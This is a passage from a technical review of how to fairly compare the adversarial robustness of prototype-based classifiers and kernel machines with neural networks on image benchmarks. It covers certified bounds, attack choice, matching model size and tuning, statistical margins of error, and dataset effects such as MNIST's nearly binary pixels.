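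The theorem explains little of the 53% because its guarantee is in ℓ2. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 5.6. This is almost twice the average length that the C&W attack needed to change the label, so an ℓ2 guarantee could not cover the whole ℓ∞ budget for most images.

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-GLVQ has the highest accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but the mean C&W distance is 0.194 for GLVQ both with and without the penalty. The penalty limited the stretching but didn't make the labels any harder to change in ℓ2, as one would expect if the embedding had mostly just shrunk. Khan and colleagues report in their results that the penalty clearly helps the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, but they write in their discussion that it doesn't help them at all.

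The order changes again on Imagenette. The SVM with the penalty does best under PGD while accuracies are still substantial, and Lipschitz-GLVQ comes second. Under FGSM, Lipschitz-GLVQ leads from a budget of about 0.016 and keeps 10.8% accuracy at the largest budget, compared with 3.7% for the next group of models. The PGD results are better evidence here, although Khan and colleagues rely mainly on the FGSM results because they vary little between the five folds. A weak attack can also give very stable results.

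The C&W distances for GLVQ on Imagenette are 0.387 without the penalty and 0.414 with it, a difference within one standard deviation. Both fall between the distances from two runs of the linear head without the penalty, 0.36 and 0.46, so the C&W results don't show which head is more robust either.

### What the design can and cannot isolate

Sharing a frozen embedding is a good way to test the head, because any difference between heads on the same embedding cannot come from the network. Khan and colleagues also apply every attack in raw pixel units, which avoids the normalisation errors described earlier, and they report whole robustness curves. But GLVQ with one prototype per class is a linear classifier, so all three heads divide the embedding space with flat boundaries and differ only in where they place them.

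The attacks differ too, because PGD and FGSM raise the cross-entropy for the linear and SVM heads but the GLVQ loss for the GLVQ head. An attack on GLVQ's relative distance μ can move the input away from the only boundary, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Something similar may happen here for some images, which would make GLVQ look more robust than it is. Rewriting the GLVQ head as a linear layer, as Khan and colleagues did with the SVM, and attacking all three heads with the same margin loss would fix this. GLVQ is also ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the C&W attack, which has its own margin term, so part of the advantage is probably real.

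The tests use a single random start and no AutoAttack, a limitation that Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

A more important problem is that none of the six models had adversarial training, so the study compares a lightly defended prototype model with almost undefended alternatives. On MNIST, CROWN-IBP has a proven robust accuracy of 93.0% at ℓ∞ 0.3, and therefore at least that at 0.20, where Lipschitz-GLVQ has at most about 53%. On CIFAR-10, its mean C&W distance is 0.194, so at most 39% of the attacked images can have a distance of 0.5 or more. The ResNet-18 with adversarial training in ℓ2 has a robust accuracy of 77.1% at that budget. It is a much larger network, but the gap is so wide that these results don't suggest the penalty can replace adversarial training.

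### Attacking the wrong loss

Khan and colleagues report a mistake that others could easily repeat. In preliminary experiments with L = 1, they gave the attack the full training loss, including the penalty on stretching. Part of each attack step then went to raising a term that has no influence on the label, so the models appeared much more robust than they were. The attack should raise only a loss that depends on the classifier's decision.

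The warning casts some doubt on the earlier conference paper, because Khalid and Paaßen also used L = 1. They tested the linear and GLVQ heads on the same three datasets using only FGSM and found that only GLVQ with the penalty consistently outperformed the others. The longer study found that the penalty has almost no effect once L exceeds about 0.7, because ordinary training already keeps noise from being stretched by more than that. It is therefore hard to see how a penalty with L = 1 could have improved robustness much. Neither paper links the mistake to the published curves, but an attack on the wrong loss would produce this kind of result.

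The conference paper's MNIST budgets also go up to 6.0. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 1 already allows every possible image, so either the paper used different units or the attack produced pixel values outside the valid range.

### Measuring the budget in the embedding itself

Another way to keep the guarantee is to measure the perturbation in the embedding space. If the distance between two images x and y is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖, then L = 1 by definition, and the guarantee is the margin in that space.

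Voráček and Hein trained prototypes in the feature space of LPIPS, a distance designed to reflect how different two images look to people. LPIPS runs both images through a fixed network, here AlexNet, scales the vector at each position of several layers to a standard length, and measures the Euclidean distance between the results. They then applied their Euclidean certificates in this space.

Only some points in the embedding space correspond to images. The entries of an embedding are never negative, and each of its parts has a fixed length, so all embeddings lie on pieces of spheres. No attack can end at a point off these surfaces. Excluding such points exactly would require solving a non-convex optimisation problem, but its dual is convex and still gives a valid lower bound. Using this bound greatly increased the certified distances.

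On CIFAR-10, the classifier has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified robust accuracy in LPIPS. Its accuracy falls to 70.3% under an attack designed for LPIPS, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. Voráček and Hein cite a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained against LPIPS perturbations, which has 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% under attack. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 9.8%, so the prototype classifier is certainly more robust in this threat model.

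In the usual norms, however, the prototype classifier is weak:

| Norm | Budgets | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 49%, 23%, 2%, 0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.14, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 51%, 29%, 5%, 0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues found that networks trained against LPIPS perturbations also resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used in training. Voráček and Hein note that their prototypes do not show this transfer, although they are much more robust to LPIPS perturbations.

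### Is it fair to use the classifier's own distance?

Robustness measured in a classifier's own distance matters only if there are independent reasons to care about that distance. For example, suppose we define the distance between two images as 0 if a classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality. But no attack with a budget below 1 can change a label, so the robust accuracy of even the worst network equals its clean accuracy.

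There are reasons to test with LPIPS that don't depend on the prototype classifier. LPIPS predates the classifier, and Voráček and Hein cite evidence that it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The ResNet-50 was also trained against LPIPS perturbations, so both models were prepared for the test. Researchers accept ℓ∞ tests of networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and choosing a distance for the prototypes is a similar kind of preparation.

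The two classifiers were not equally prepared, though. The prototype classifier uses the same AlexNet features as LPIPS, so a pixel change that leaves these features unchanged does not increase the LPIPS distance, but it also has no effect on the label. The ResNet-50 uses its own features, so a change that barely affects the AlexNet features may still alter its decision. Adversarial training can reduce this weakness, whereas the prototype classifier avoids it by construction.

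The pixel results are also evidence against LPIPS as a threat model. About 40% of the test images have an LPIPS certificate, but only 2% keep their correct label at ℓ∞ 4/255. So for roughly 38% of the images, the label can be flipped by a pixel change of at most 4/255, which a person would hardly notice. The certificate implies that this change lies outside the LPIPS budget. LPIPS assigns such changes a large distance because AlexNet, like other networks without adversarial training, is sensitive to them.

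The comparison is therefore a fair test of robustness in LPIPS, because the distance has an independent justification and the rival model was trained for it. It does not show that the prototypes are more robust in general. A study that measures robustness in the distance that the classifier itself uses should also report results in a pixel norm, as Voráček and Hein did.

### A certificate for many prototypes at once

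Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, study models that combine evidence from many prototypes instead of using only the nearest. Each prototype, which they call a component, can serve several classes. The model detects component w with strength

exp(−‖x − w‖/σ)

This strength is 1 at the component and falls towards zero with distance, and σ sets how fast. Such functions are called radial basis functions (RBFs). The score of a class is a weighted sum of these strengths, with weights that add up to one. The absence of a component can also count as evidence for a class. For example, a bird without a cardinal's broad beak is more likely to be a vermilion flycatcher.

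The certificate is easiest to derive when only presence counts and all components share one σ. If the attacker moves x by r, every distance changes by at most r, so every strength changes by a factor between e^(−r/σ) and e^(r/σ). In the worst case, the correct class's score p falls by the first factor and a wrong class's score q rises by the second. The correct class stays ahead as long as

r < (σ/2) · ln(p/q)

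For example, with σ = 2, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the label is safe up to r = ln 3, or about 1.1. If each class has a single component, the formula reduces to the hypothesis margin. The full theorem also covers absent components and different values of σ, but it uses the smallest σ in the model, so one very narrow component can make the bound very loose.

The table gives results on MNIST, in per cent, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. All the models work directly on pixels, with 20 components or two prototypes per class.

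| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| RBF network with unconstrained weights | 92.2 | 61.9 | – |
| Component model | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Component model trained on its certificate | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Tangent LVQ | 94.1 | 81.4 | 63.7 |
| Component model with tangent distance | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| The same trained on its certificate | 91.9 | 70.8 | 1.6 |

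Training on the certificate raises the component model's certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowers its accuracy under AutoAttack by five points. With the tangent distance, that accuracy falls by almost 14 points. The certified bound is so loose that improving it may not make the model more robust.

Part of the looseness is avoidable. Moving x by r changes its distance to a subspace by at most r, as noted earlier, but Saralajew and colleagues allow for a change of 2r and therefore halve the certificate for the tangent distance. Their certificates at a budget of 0.5 therefore also hold at 1.0. A variant of the last model in the table that uses plain instead of squared distances has a certified accuracy of 61.0% at 0.5 and 29.3% at 1.0. The tighter bound would raise the second figure to 61.0%, close to the 63.2% of tangent LVQ with plain distances.

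None of this yet carries over to deep models. Saralajew and colleagues put their classifier on top of a deep network and reached 87.8% accuracy on a dataset of bird species, compared with 85.8% for the best competing model they list. But this version detects components with normalised inner products, because exponential functions did not train reliably on a deep network, and the theorem doesn't apply to normalised inner products. They also ran no attacks on the deep version. Even with exponential functions, the guarantee would hold only in the embedding space, and a guarantee for pixels would need a bound on L.

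### Adversarial training through the embedding

The most direct remedy is to train the embedding against attacks on the pixels. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, do this with a ResNet-18 that has one prototype per class. Their method, Adv-DPNP, gives all prototypes the same length, so the nearest prototype to an embedding is the one with the largest inner product. The prototypes therefore also serve as the weights of an ordinary linear layer, and the model differs from a standard network mainly in its training loss.

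That loss has four parts:

- cross-entropy on the clean and the perturbed image;
- the squared distance from each embedding to the prototype of its class;
- the TRADES penalty for the two images;
- a reward for distance between each prototype and its nearest rival.

Perturbed images update the network but don't move the prototypes, so an attack cannot drag a class's prototype towards another class.

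Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained all the methods in the table on the same architecture for 110 epochs, with ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, and AT-HE scales embeddings and weights to a fixed length. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% / 48.2% | 57.9% / 25.0% |
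| TRADES | 81.4% / 49.0% | 58.0% / 25.1% |
| MART | 79.6% / 48.2% | 53.6% / 25.6% |
| AT-HE | 80.3% / 47.3% | 57.1% / 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% / 49.2% | 59.8% / 25.4% |

This comparison is much better than one with undefended networks. Adv-DPNP has the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, by 0.9 and 1.8 points. Its lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is only 0.2 points, or 18 images out of 10,000, and on CIFAR-100 it comes third. With one reported run per method, differences this small could be due to chance. Its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 3.3 points on clean images to 1.6 at 4/255 and 0.2 at 8/255, so the gain is mostly in clean accuracy.

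The attack seems to have been about equally strong on all five. Going from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered Adv-DPNP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points, compared with 4.6 for ordinary adversarial training and 4.2 for TRADES. Attacking the full training loss instead of the cross-entropy lowered Adv-DPNP's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and it was still 52.5% after 500 steps of PGD. These checks show no sign of gradient masking specific to the prototypes.

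Adv-DPNP improved the embeddings much more than the robustness. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divided the scatter of embeddings within classes by the scatter between classes, so lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. For perturbed CIFAR-10 images, this ratio was 0.161 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.084 with Adv-DPNP. The ratio nearly halved, while robust accuracy rose by one point. The measure uses PGD perturbations, which are weaker than AutoAttack's, and an average ratio can improve a lot without helping the images nearest the decision boundary.

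A better training recipe for an ordinary network helps more here than prototypes do. The 18-layer RobustBench network trained on CIFAR-10 alone scores 1.1 points higher than Adv-DPNP on clean images and 3.3 points higher under AutoAttack.

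## Holding accuracy, model size and training equal

Two classifiers that face equally strong attacks in the same norm and at the same budget can still differ in clean accuracy, size, training data and tuning. All of these affect robust accuracy, so if one classifier scores higher, its design may not be the reason.

### Which images to count

Suppose classifier A has a clean accuracy of 97% and a robust accuracy of 77%, while classifier B has 99% and 75%. A's robust accuracy, measured over all test images, is two points higher. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) instead divides the accuracy under perturbation by the clean accuracy. This gives the retention rate, the share of correctly labelled images that stay correctly labelled. It is 77/97 = 79.4% for A and 75/99 = 75.8% for B, so A's lead grows to 3.6 points.

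The retention rate can also reverse a ranking. In the 2019 comparison, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, GLVQ with one prototype per class has a lower robust accuracy than the adversarially trained network (49% against 52%) but a higher retention rate (59% against 53%), because its clean accuracy is only 83%. The images that a weak classifier mislabels without an attack are mostly difficult ones that are easy to attack. Its retention rate excludes them, whereas a better classifier labels them correctly and then mislabels many of them under attack.

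In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every image "7" has a retention rate of 100%, because no perturbation can change its answer, but its robust accuracy on MNIST is only about 10%. The 2020 paper gives a similar example, an untrained model with random outputs, and therefore compares retention rates only between networks of similar clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy over all images measures how often the classifier is right when every input is attacked. The retention rate measures how often an attack fails on images that the classifier had right, which is sometimes more useful to know. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies the paths of PGD attacks only on correctly classified images, because misclassified ones can look stable for trivial reasons. It reports robust accuracy over all 10,000 images separately. To compare how far images lie from two classifiers' boundaries, a researcher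 can use the images that both label correctly. This gives both classifiers the same denominator, but the shared images are easier than the test set as a whole.

Clean accuracy still matters alongside either score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. If a share q of the inputs is attacked, overall accuracy in per cent is 97 − 20q for A and 99 − 24q for B. These are equal at q = 0.5, so B is the better choice unless more than half of the inputs are attacked. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers pick images at random.

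Another option is to equalize clean accuracy before comparing robustness. Many methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness, such as β in TRADES or the noise level in randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) proposes tuning the noise of each smoothed classifier to maximize its average certified radius at a required clean accuracy, then comparing the radii. Repeating this at many accuracies traces what *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) calls the accuracy–robustness Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. This works only where the two families' accuracies overlap. On CIFAR-10, prototypes reach 49% on raw pixels, and a network weakened to that accuracy would be too inaccurate to deploy.

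### Two questions about training

Asking which family is more robust can mean comparing them after training for accuracy alone, or after the best known robust training for each.

The 2019 study answers the first version of the question on MNIST if the comparison is with the plain network. Tangent LVQ with ten prototypes per class is more robust than that network in all three norms, though only barely in ℓ∞. The argument for comparing models this way is that adversarial training is a separate technique that could be applied to either family. It also takes a lot of computation and is tied to one norm, and a defender may not know in advance which norm an attack will use, so a design that is robust without it has a real advantage.

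The objection to training both models without attacks is that their training still differs, because GLVQ's loss rewards relative margins and the usual network loss doesn't. An undefended network is also a very weak baseline.

Comparing the best model from each family matches the choice a user faces. But far more people have worked on robust training for networks than for prototypes, so the result partly reflects research effort and may change over time. The remedy is to train the prototype model better, as Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did with Adv-DPNP, rather than weaken the network.

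Some comparisons mix the two questions by testing a prototype model without adversarial training against a network with it. Whether this is unfair to the prototype model depends on the result. If the prototype model is more robust than a network trained as well as possible for that norm and budget, then the best prototype model is also more robust than the best network, because adversarial training is optional. If the prototype model is less robust, the difference in training alone may explain the result. Tangent LVQ was much less robust in ℓ∞ than the adversarially trained network, which is good evidence about which of the two models to deploy but poor evidence about which design is more robust.

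### Identical training can be unequal

Training both families the same way doesn't guarantee fairness either, as a dispute about two kinds of neural network shows. Several papers had claimed that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these papers had compared a convolutional network of 25 million parameters with a transformer of 86 million, and had trained them differently. They instead chose a transformer of 22 million parameters, with nearly the same clean accuracy on ImageNet as the convolutional network.

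They then trained both the transformer and the convolutional network adversarially at ℓ∞ 4/255. The transformer's usual recipe includes strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which, combined with the attacks, made the images too hard to learn from. Its accuracy under a five-step attack was about 4%, but rose to about 44% when the augmentation increased gradually over the first ten epochs. With the convolutional network's recipe, the transformer trained stably but lost 8.4 points under a 100-step attack. The convolutional network's training collapsed when it used the transformer's optimiser.

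With a training recipe suited to each, the transformer reached 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the convolutional network 26.4%. Bai and colleagues then gave the convolutional network the transformer's smoother activation function, and its robust accuracy rose to 35.5%, so this one component accounted for the nine-point gap. The result shows only that the convolutional network can match that particular transformer. Further tuning of the transformer might have reopened the gap.

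Equal training should mean searching equally hard for a good training recipe for prototype-based classifiers and for neural networks, while letting each family use its own optimiser and settings.

### Kernel machines against neural networks

The closest recent model for a broad comparison across families comes from Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. A kernel machine gives each class the score

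f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ, the αᵢ are learned weights, and the kernel K measures similarity. The Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), and the Gaussian kernel uses the squared distance. Like a prototype classifier, a kernel machine decides by distances to stored examples, but it adds up evidence from all of them instead of taking the nearest.

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with three losses: squared error (kernel ridge regression, KRR), the SVM's hinge loss, and the logistic loss (kernel logistic regression, KLR). They compared these with a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and a 28-layer WideResNet. The main datasets were Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST with more test digits), which all have the same format as MNIST. They attacked the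 models using 100-step PGD and APGD, both with the cross-entropy loss and budgets of up to 55/255 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ2, and used the lower of the two accuracies.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD at six ℓ∞ budgets, for models without adversarial training.

| Dataset | Model | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 20/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Laplacian KRR | 90.3 | 81.2 | 66.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 | 11.7 |
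| | LeNet | 90.5 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | WideResNet | 93.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KMNIST | Laplacian KRR | 92.6 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 82.5 | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| | LeNet | 95.5 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 17.6 |
| | WideResNet | 98.6 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 84.2 | 30.7 | 1.0 |
| QMNIST | Laplacian KRR | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 89.6 | 61.8 |
| | LeNet | 98.9 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 93.4 | 79.7 | 35.5 |
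| | WideResNet | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 75.9 | 1.7 |

The Fashion-MNIST result is the most convincing because KRR and LeNet have almost the same clean accuracy, yet KRR leads by 39 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than normally trained networks, including networks larger than LeNet. On two of the three datasets, KMNIST and QMNIST, their table supports this only at large budgets, since the WideResNet beats KRR at every budget up to 12/255 and loses to it from 20/255.

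They also report that Gaussian KLR outperforms adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST at 40/255, it keeps 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network. But these networks had trained at 16/255, so the test used two and a half times their training budget. (For the Gaussian SVM, the text gives 16.2% in the same test, while a table in the appendix gives 3.9%.)

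The adversarially trained networks are also far from the best available. On QMNIST, they were trained with perturbations of size 24/255, or about 0.09. Gaussian KLR's accuracy falls to 65% by 0.22, the largest size tested, so it can be at most 65% at 0.3. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly the same as QMNIST's, CROWN-IBP has a proven robust accuracy of 93.0% at 0.3. The study therefore gives fair evidence about models trained for accuracy alone, but little evidence about the best models of each family.

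Kernel machines can also be trained for robustness. Yadav and colleagues developed a method that penalises the gradient of the class scores at the training images. Gaussian KLR trained this way had a clean accuracy of 88.4% on KMNIST and kept 82.4% at 20/255, compared with 69.5% for the Laplacian KRR in the table.

Another variant, the recursive feature machine, learns a linear map of the input before measuring distances, much as matrix LVQ does, and with a similar effect. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the map raised a Gaussian kernel's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy at 4/255 from 46.0% to 36.1%. At 2/255, the version with the map was still more accurate over all images (56.6% against 53.9%), although its retention rate was far lower (69% against 86%).

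Results outside the main datasets are mixed. On five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the kernel machines mostly beat the fully connected network, by up to four points, but LeNet was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. On tabular data, under an attack that keeps each record plausible, the fully connected network did much better on the Adult income data, at 64% compared with 51% for KRR, but a kernel method led on two other datasets.

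The attacks are the study's main weakness. APGD with cross-entropy is only one of AutoAttack's four components, and no attack used a margin loss. The check for gradient masking could also easily have missed it. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss along random directions. SPSA was weaker than PGD against all but one type of model, which they take as confirmation that no gradients were masked. But SPSA tries to increase the same loss and was very weak here. On KMNIST at 40/255, KRR kept 61% accuracy under SPSA and 14% under PGD.

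The exception was a Laplacian random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel machine with random functions of the input. On KMNIST at 8/255, it appeared to keep 85% under PGD but kept only 30% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks built for networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this is unlikely. A margin-loss attack and a test at a budget of 0.5, where every classifier must fail, would help settle the question.

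Finally, they estimated the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation for a few hundred images per dataset. On KMNIST, the median was nearly twice as large for KLR as for the adversarially trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST, they used only the 388 sampled images that all models classified correctly. This is reasonable for comparing distances, but it hides Gaussian KLR's lower clean accuracy, which is 87.0% compared with LeNet's 90.5%.

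### What equal size can mean

Model size is usually measured by parameter count, but a model with more parameters can need less computation. In the 2019 study, about a million parameters allowed 128 GLVQ prototypes per class but only ten tangent prototypes. The plain network has about 225,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Saralajew and colleagues give. The GLVQ model has more than four times as many, yet it needs only 1.0 million multiplications to classify an image, while the network needs about 2.6 million.

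The size of a kernel machine is even harder to measure. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels and ten classes, it has 600,000 learned weights, but it must also store 47 million pixel values and compare every new input with all 60,000 images. Within the LVQ family, the number of prototypes is a useful measure of size because it limits how complicated the decision boundary can be, but neural networks have no equivalent.

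Matching models by training compute gives yet another pairing. On one GPU, Yadav and colleagues trained KRR on Fashion-MNIST in about 30 seconds, LeNet in 4 minutes, LeNet with adversarial training in 12 minutes and the robust version of KLR in 24 hours. With a half-hour limit on training, a comparison could include the adversarially trained LeNet but not the robust KLR.

No single measure of model size suits every purpose. Memory may be limited on a phone, while a busy server may have little computation to spare per image. It makes sense to match the models on the resource that is scarce in the intended use and report the others. Testing several sizes of each model also helps, because a ranking that holds across all of them doesn't depend on how size is measured.

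Training data can matter more than model size. Generated images raised one transformer's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 17 percentage points, so both families should train with the same extra images or with none. Their augmentation should match too. When Bai and colleagues attacked ordinary ImageNet networks with small textured patches, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the convolutional network 19.7%, but the transformer had trained on images that mix parts of different photographs. With similar augmentation, the convolutional network kept 52.4%, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. In the 2019 study, the LVQ models and the plain network all trained with the same random shifts and rotations, but the adversarially trained network was downloaded with its training already complete.

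If both classifiers use the same frozen embedding, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, they share the same data and nearly all of their parameters. However, this setup can't be used to compare prototypes on pixels with a whole network.

### Tuning, random seeds and uncertainty

Yadav and colleagues did the least tuning on the convolutional networks, which are the strongest competitors. They tried 108 combinations of settings for the fully connected network, 40 for KRR and 20 for KLR, but used standard settings for LeNet and the WideResNet. For adversarial training, they tried 16 combinations for the fully connected network and four for LeNet.

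The criterion for choosing settings matters as much as the number tried. Yadav and colleagues generally kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on validation images (images held out from training). For the Laplacian kernel, a smaller σ usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, so they probably passed over more robust kernel machines. They also considered robustness when choosing σ for the robust version of KLR, which gave it an advantage. A comparison of robustness should select every model by its accuracy under attack on validation images.

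Trying more settings also raises the best score by chance. Suppose equally good settings give scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of four will then be about 0.5 points above the average, and the best of 108 about 1.3 points above it. Choosing the setting on validation images and reporting its score on test images removes the part of this gain that comes from the choice of images. Comparing one family's best model with the other's typical model causes a similar bias. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks is on average 17.9 points lower than that of the best undefended network, but 9.5 points lower than that of the median one.

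The test images are a sample, so every score has a margin of error. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 77% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points with 10,000 test images and 3.6 points with 512. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used 512 random images because attacks on its defence were slow to run. On those images, most published networks scored within 1.5 points of their results on the full test set, although one ResNet-50 scored 31.1% instead of 29.2%. The ranking stayed the same, probably in part because all the networks were tested on the same images, so an easy sample would raise all their scores.

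When two classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same n images, the margin of error on the gap between them depends on how often only one withstands the attack. If b is the number of images on which only A does and c the number on which only B does, A's lead is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 · √(b + c)/n. On 10,000 images, a lead of two points has a margin of error of 0.6 points if b = 600 and c = 400, but 1.4 points if b = 2,600 and c = 2,400. Papers rarely publish b and c, although anyone who has run the attacks can count them.

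These margins apply to two particular trained models. A claim about model families must also allow for the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, or the starting positions of the prototypes. Yadav and colleagues trained the fully connected network with several seeds, found only minor variation and reported results for one seed. If each family had five training runs, with averages of 77% and 75% and a standard deviation of one point, the two-point lead would have a margin of about 1.5 points and would probably appear again if the training were repeated. With only one run per family, there would be no way to tell whether the lead was due to the choice of seeds.

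Neither margin covers the attack's error, which can only make the score too high. A paper should therefore report this error separately, for example as the gap between accuracy under attack and a proven lower bound on robust accuracy.

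## Whether results carry over to other datasets and kinds of data

A margin of error based on 10,000 MNIST test images applies only to images from the same source. A claim that one family of classifiers is generally more robust therefore needs evidence that the ranking also holds on other kinds of data, such as photographs, text and bank records.

This question differs from transferability, which is whether an adversarial example crafted on one model also fools another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarial examples transfer well between networks, except from robust networks to ordinary ones. This helps an attacker choose a substitute model, but it doesn't show how either network would perform on a new dataset.

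A robustness result can carry over in two ways. A trained model may stay robust on images from a new source, or a training method may produce robust models on new data too. Comparisons between prototype-based classifiers and neural networks depend mostly on whether the training methods carry over, since people wouldn't use a digit classifier on photographs.

### Nearly binary pixels

Rounding MNIST's nearly binary pixels to 0 or 1 can remove large ℓ∞ perturbations. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) calls this a simple "closed-form" solution and warns that results on MNIST don't always generalise to harder tasks. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), adding a thresholding layer was enough to give an ordinary network nearly state-of-the-art robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1.

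Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested how much the pixel values matter by changing them while keeping the images recognisable. They made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by replacing each pixel value x with

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows, the pixel values move towards 0 and 1. At p = 16, 0.4 becomes 0.09 and 0.6 becomes 0.91. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.82, while the attacker's budget stays at 8/255, or about 0.03.

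They also compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that shows only the edges of each garment, so its pixels are binary. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks adversarially trained and tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 87.2 | 86.6 |

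With ordinary training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed up to p = 16, so the task had not become much easier. On Fashion-MNIST, the edge images were harder for an ordinary network (88.3% accuracy compared with 92.7%) but much easier to classify robustly, so a dataset that is harder to classify is not always a harder test of robustness.

Ding and colleagues attacked only with PGD, which may overstate robustness on nearly binary images, as it did on MNIST. But they also trained networks with provable guarantees, and the proven bound on robust error was 3.0% on MNIST with pixels rounded to 0 or 1, compared with 37.7% on the original MNIST. A weak attack is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the effect.

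Wider gaps between the classes explain only part of this difference. Ding and colleagues rescaled the original and the rounded MNIST images so that the average distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. The attack then left 91.3% of the predictions unchanged on the blurred images, 94.6% on the originals and 98.6% on the rounded ones. Matching attack budgets by the distances between classes, as suggested earlier for comparing norms, would therefore not make two datasets equally hard.

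Prototype classifiers that use Euclidean distance don't benefit from binary pixels in this way. At ℓ∞ 0.3 on MNIST, Schott and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 22% for a nearest-neighbour classifier and 64% for the network with rounded inputs. Rounding the inputs to a prototype classifier would also cancel any change of up to 0.3 to a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Part of the 2019 ℓ∞ gap between GLVQ and the adversarially trained network may therefore reflect this one step. An evaluator could test this by adding rounding to GLVQ.

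Thresholding can also erase changes that matter. Suppose an attacker adds a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.49 to a 1 on a black background, so that a person would read it as a 7. Rounding removes the stroke, and the classifier still labels the image a 1. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) constructs such images for a thresholding model. A measurement of robust accuracy at a budget near 0.5 would count the unchanged label as correct.

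### Euclidean distance on digits and photographs

In ℓ2, MNIST also helps prototype classifiers because images of the same digit tend to have strokes on the same pixels. This alignment comes from the dataset's makers, who scaled every digit to fit a 20 × 20 box and centred it. *Monge's Optimal Transport Distance for Image Classification* (2016) reports an error of only 3.12% for a nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance, and notes that results could be very different without this centring.

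A calculation shows why. If a white stroke 20 pixels tall and two pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, so the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. This is twice the smallest distance that Risse and colleagues found between MNIST digits with different labels.

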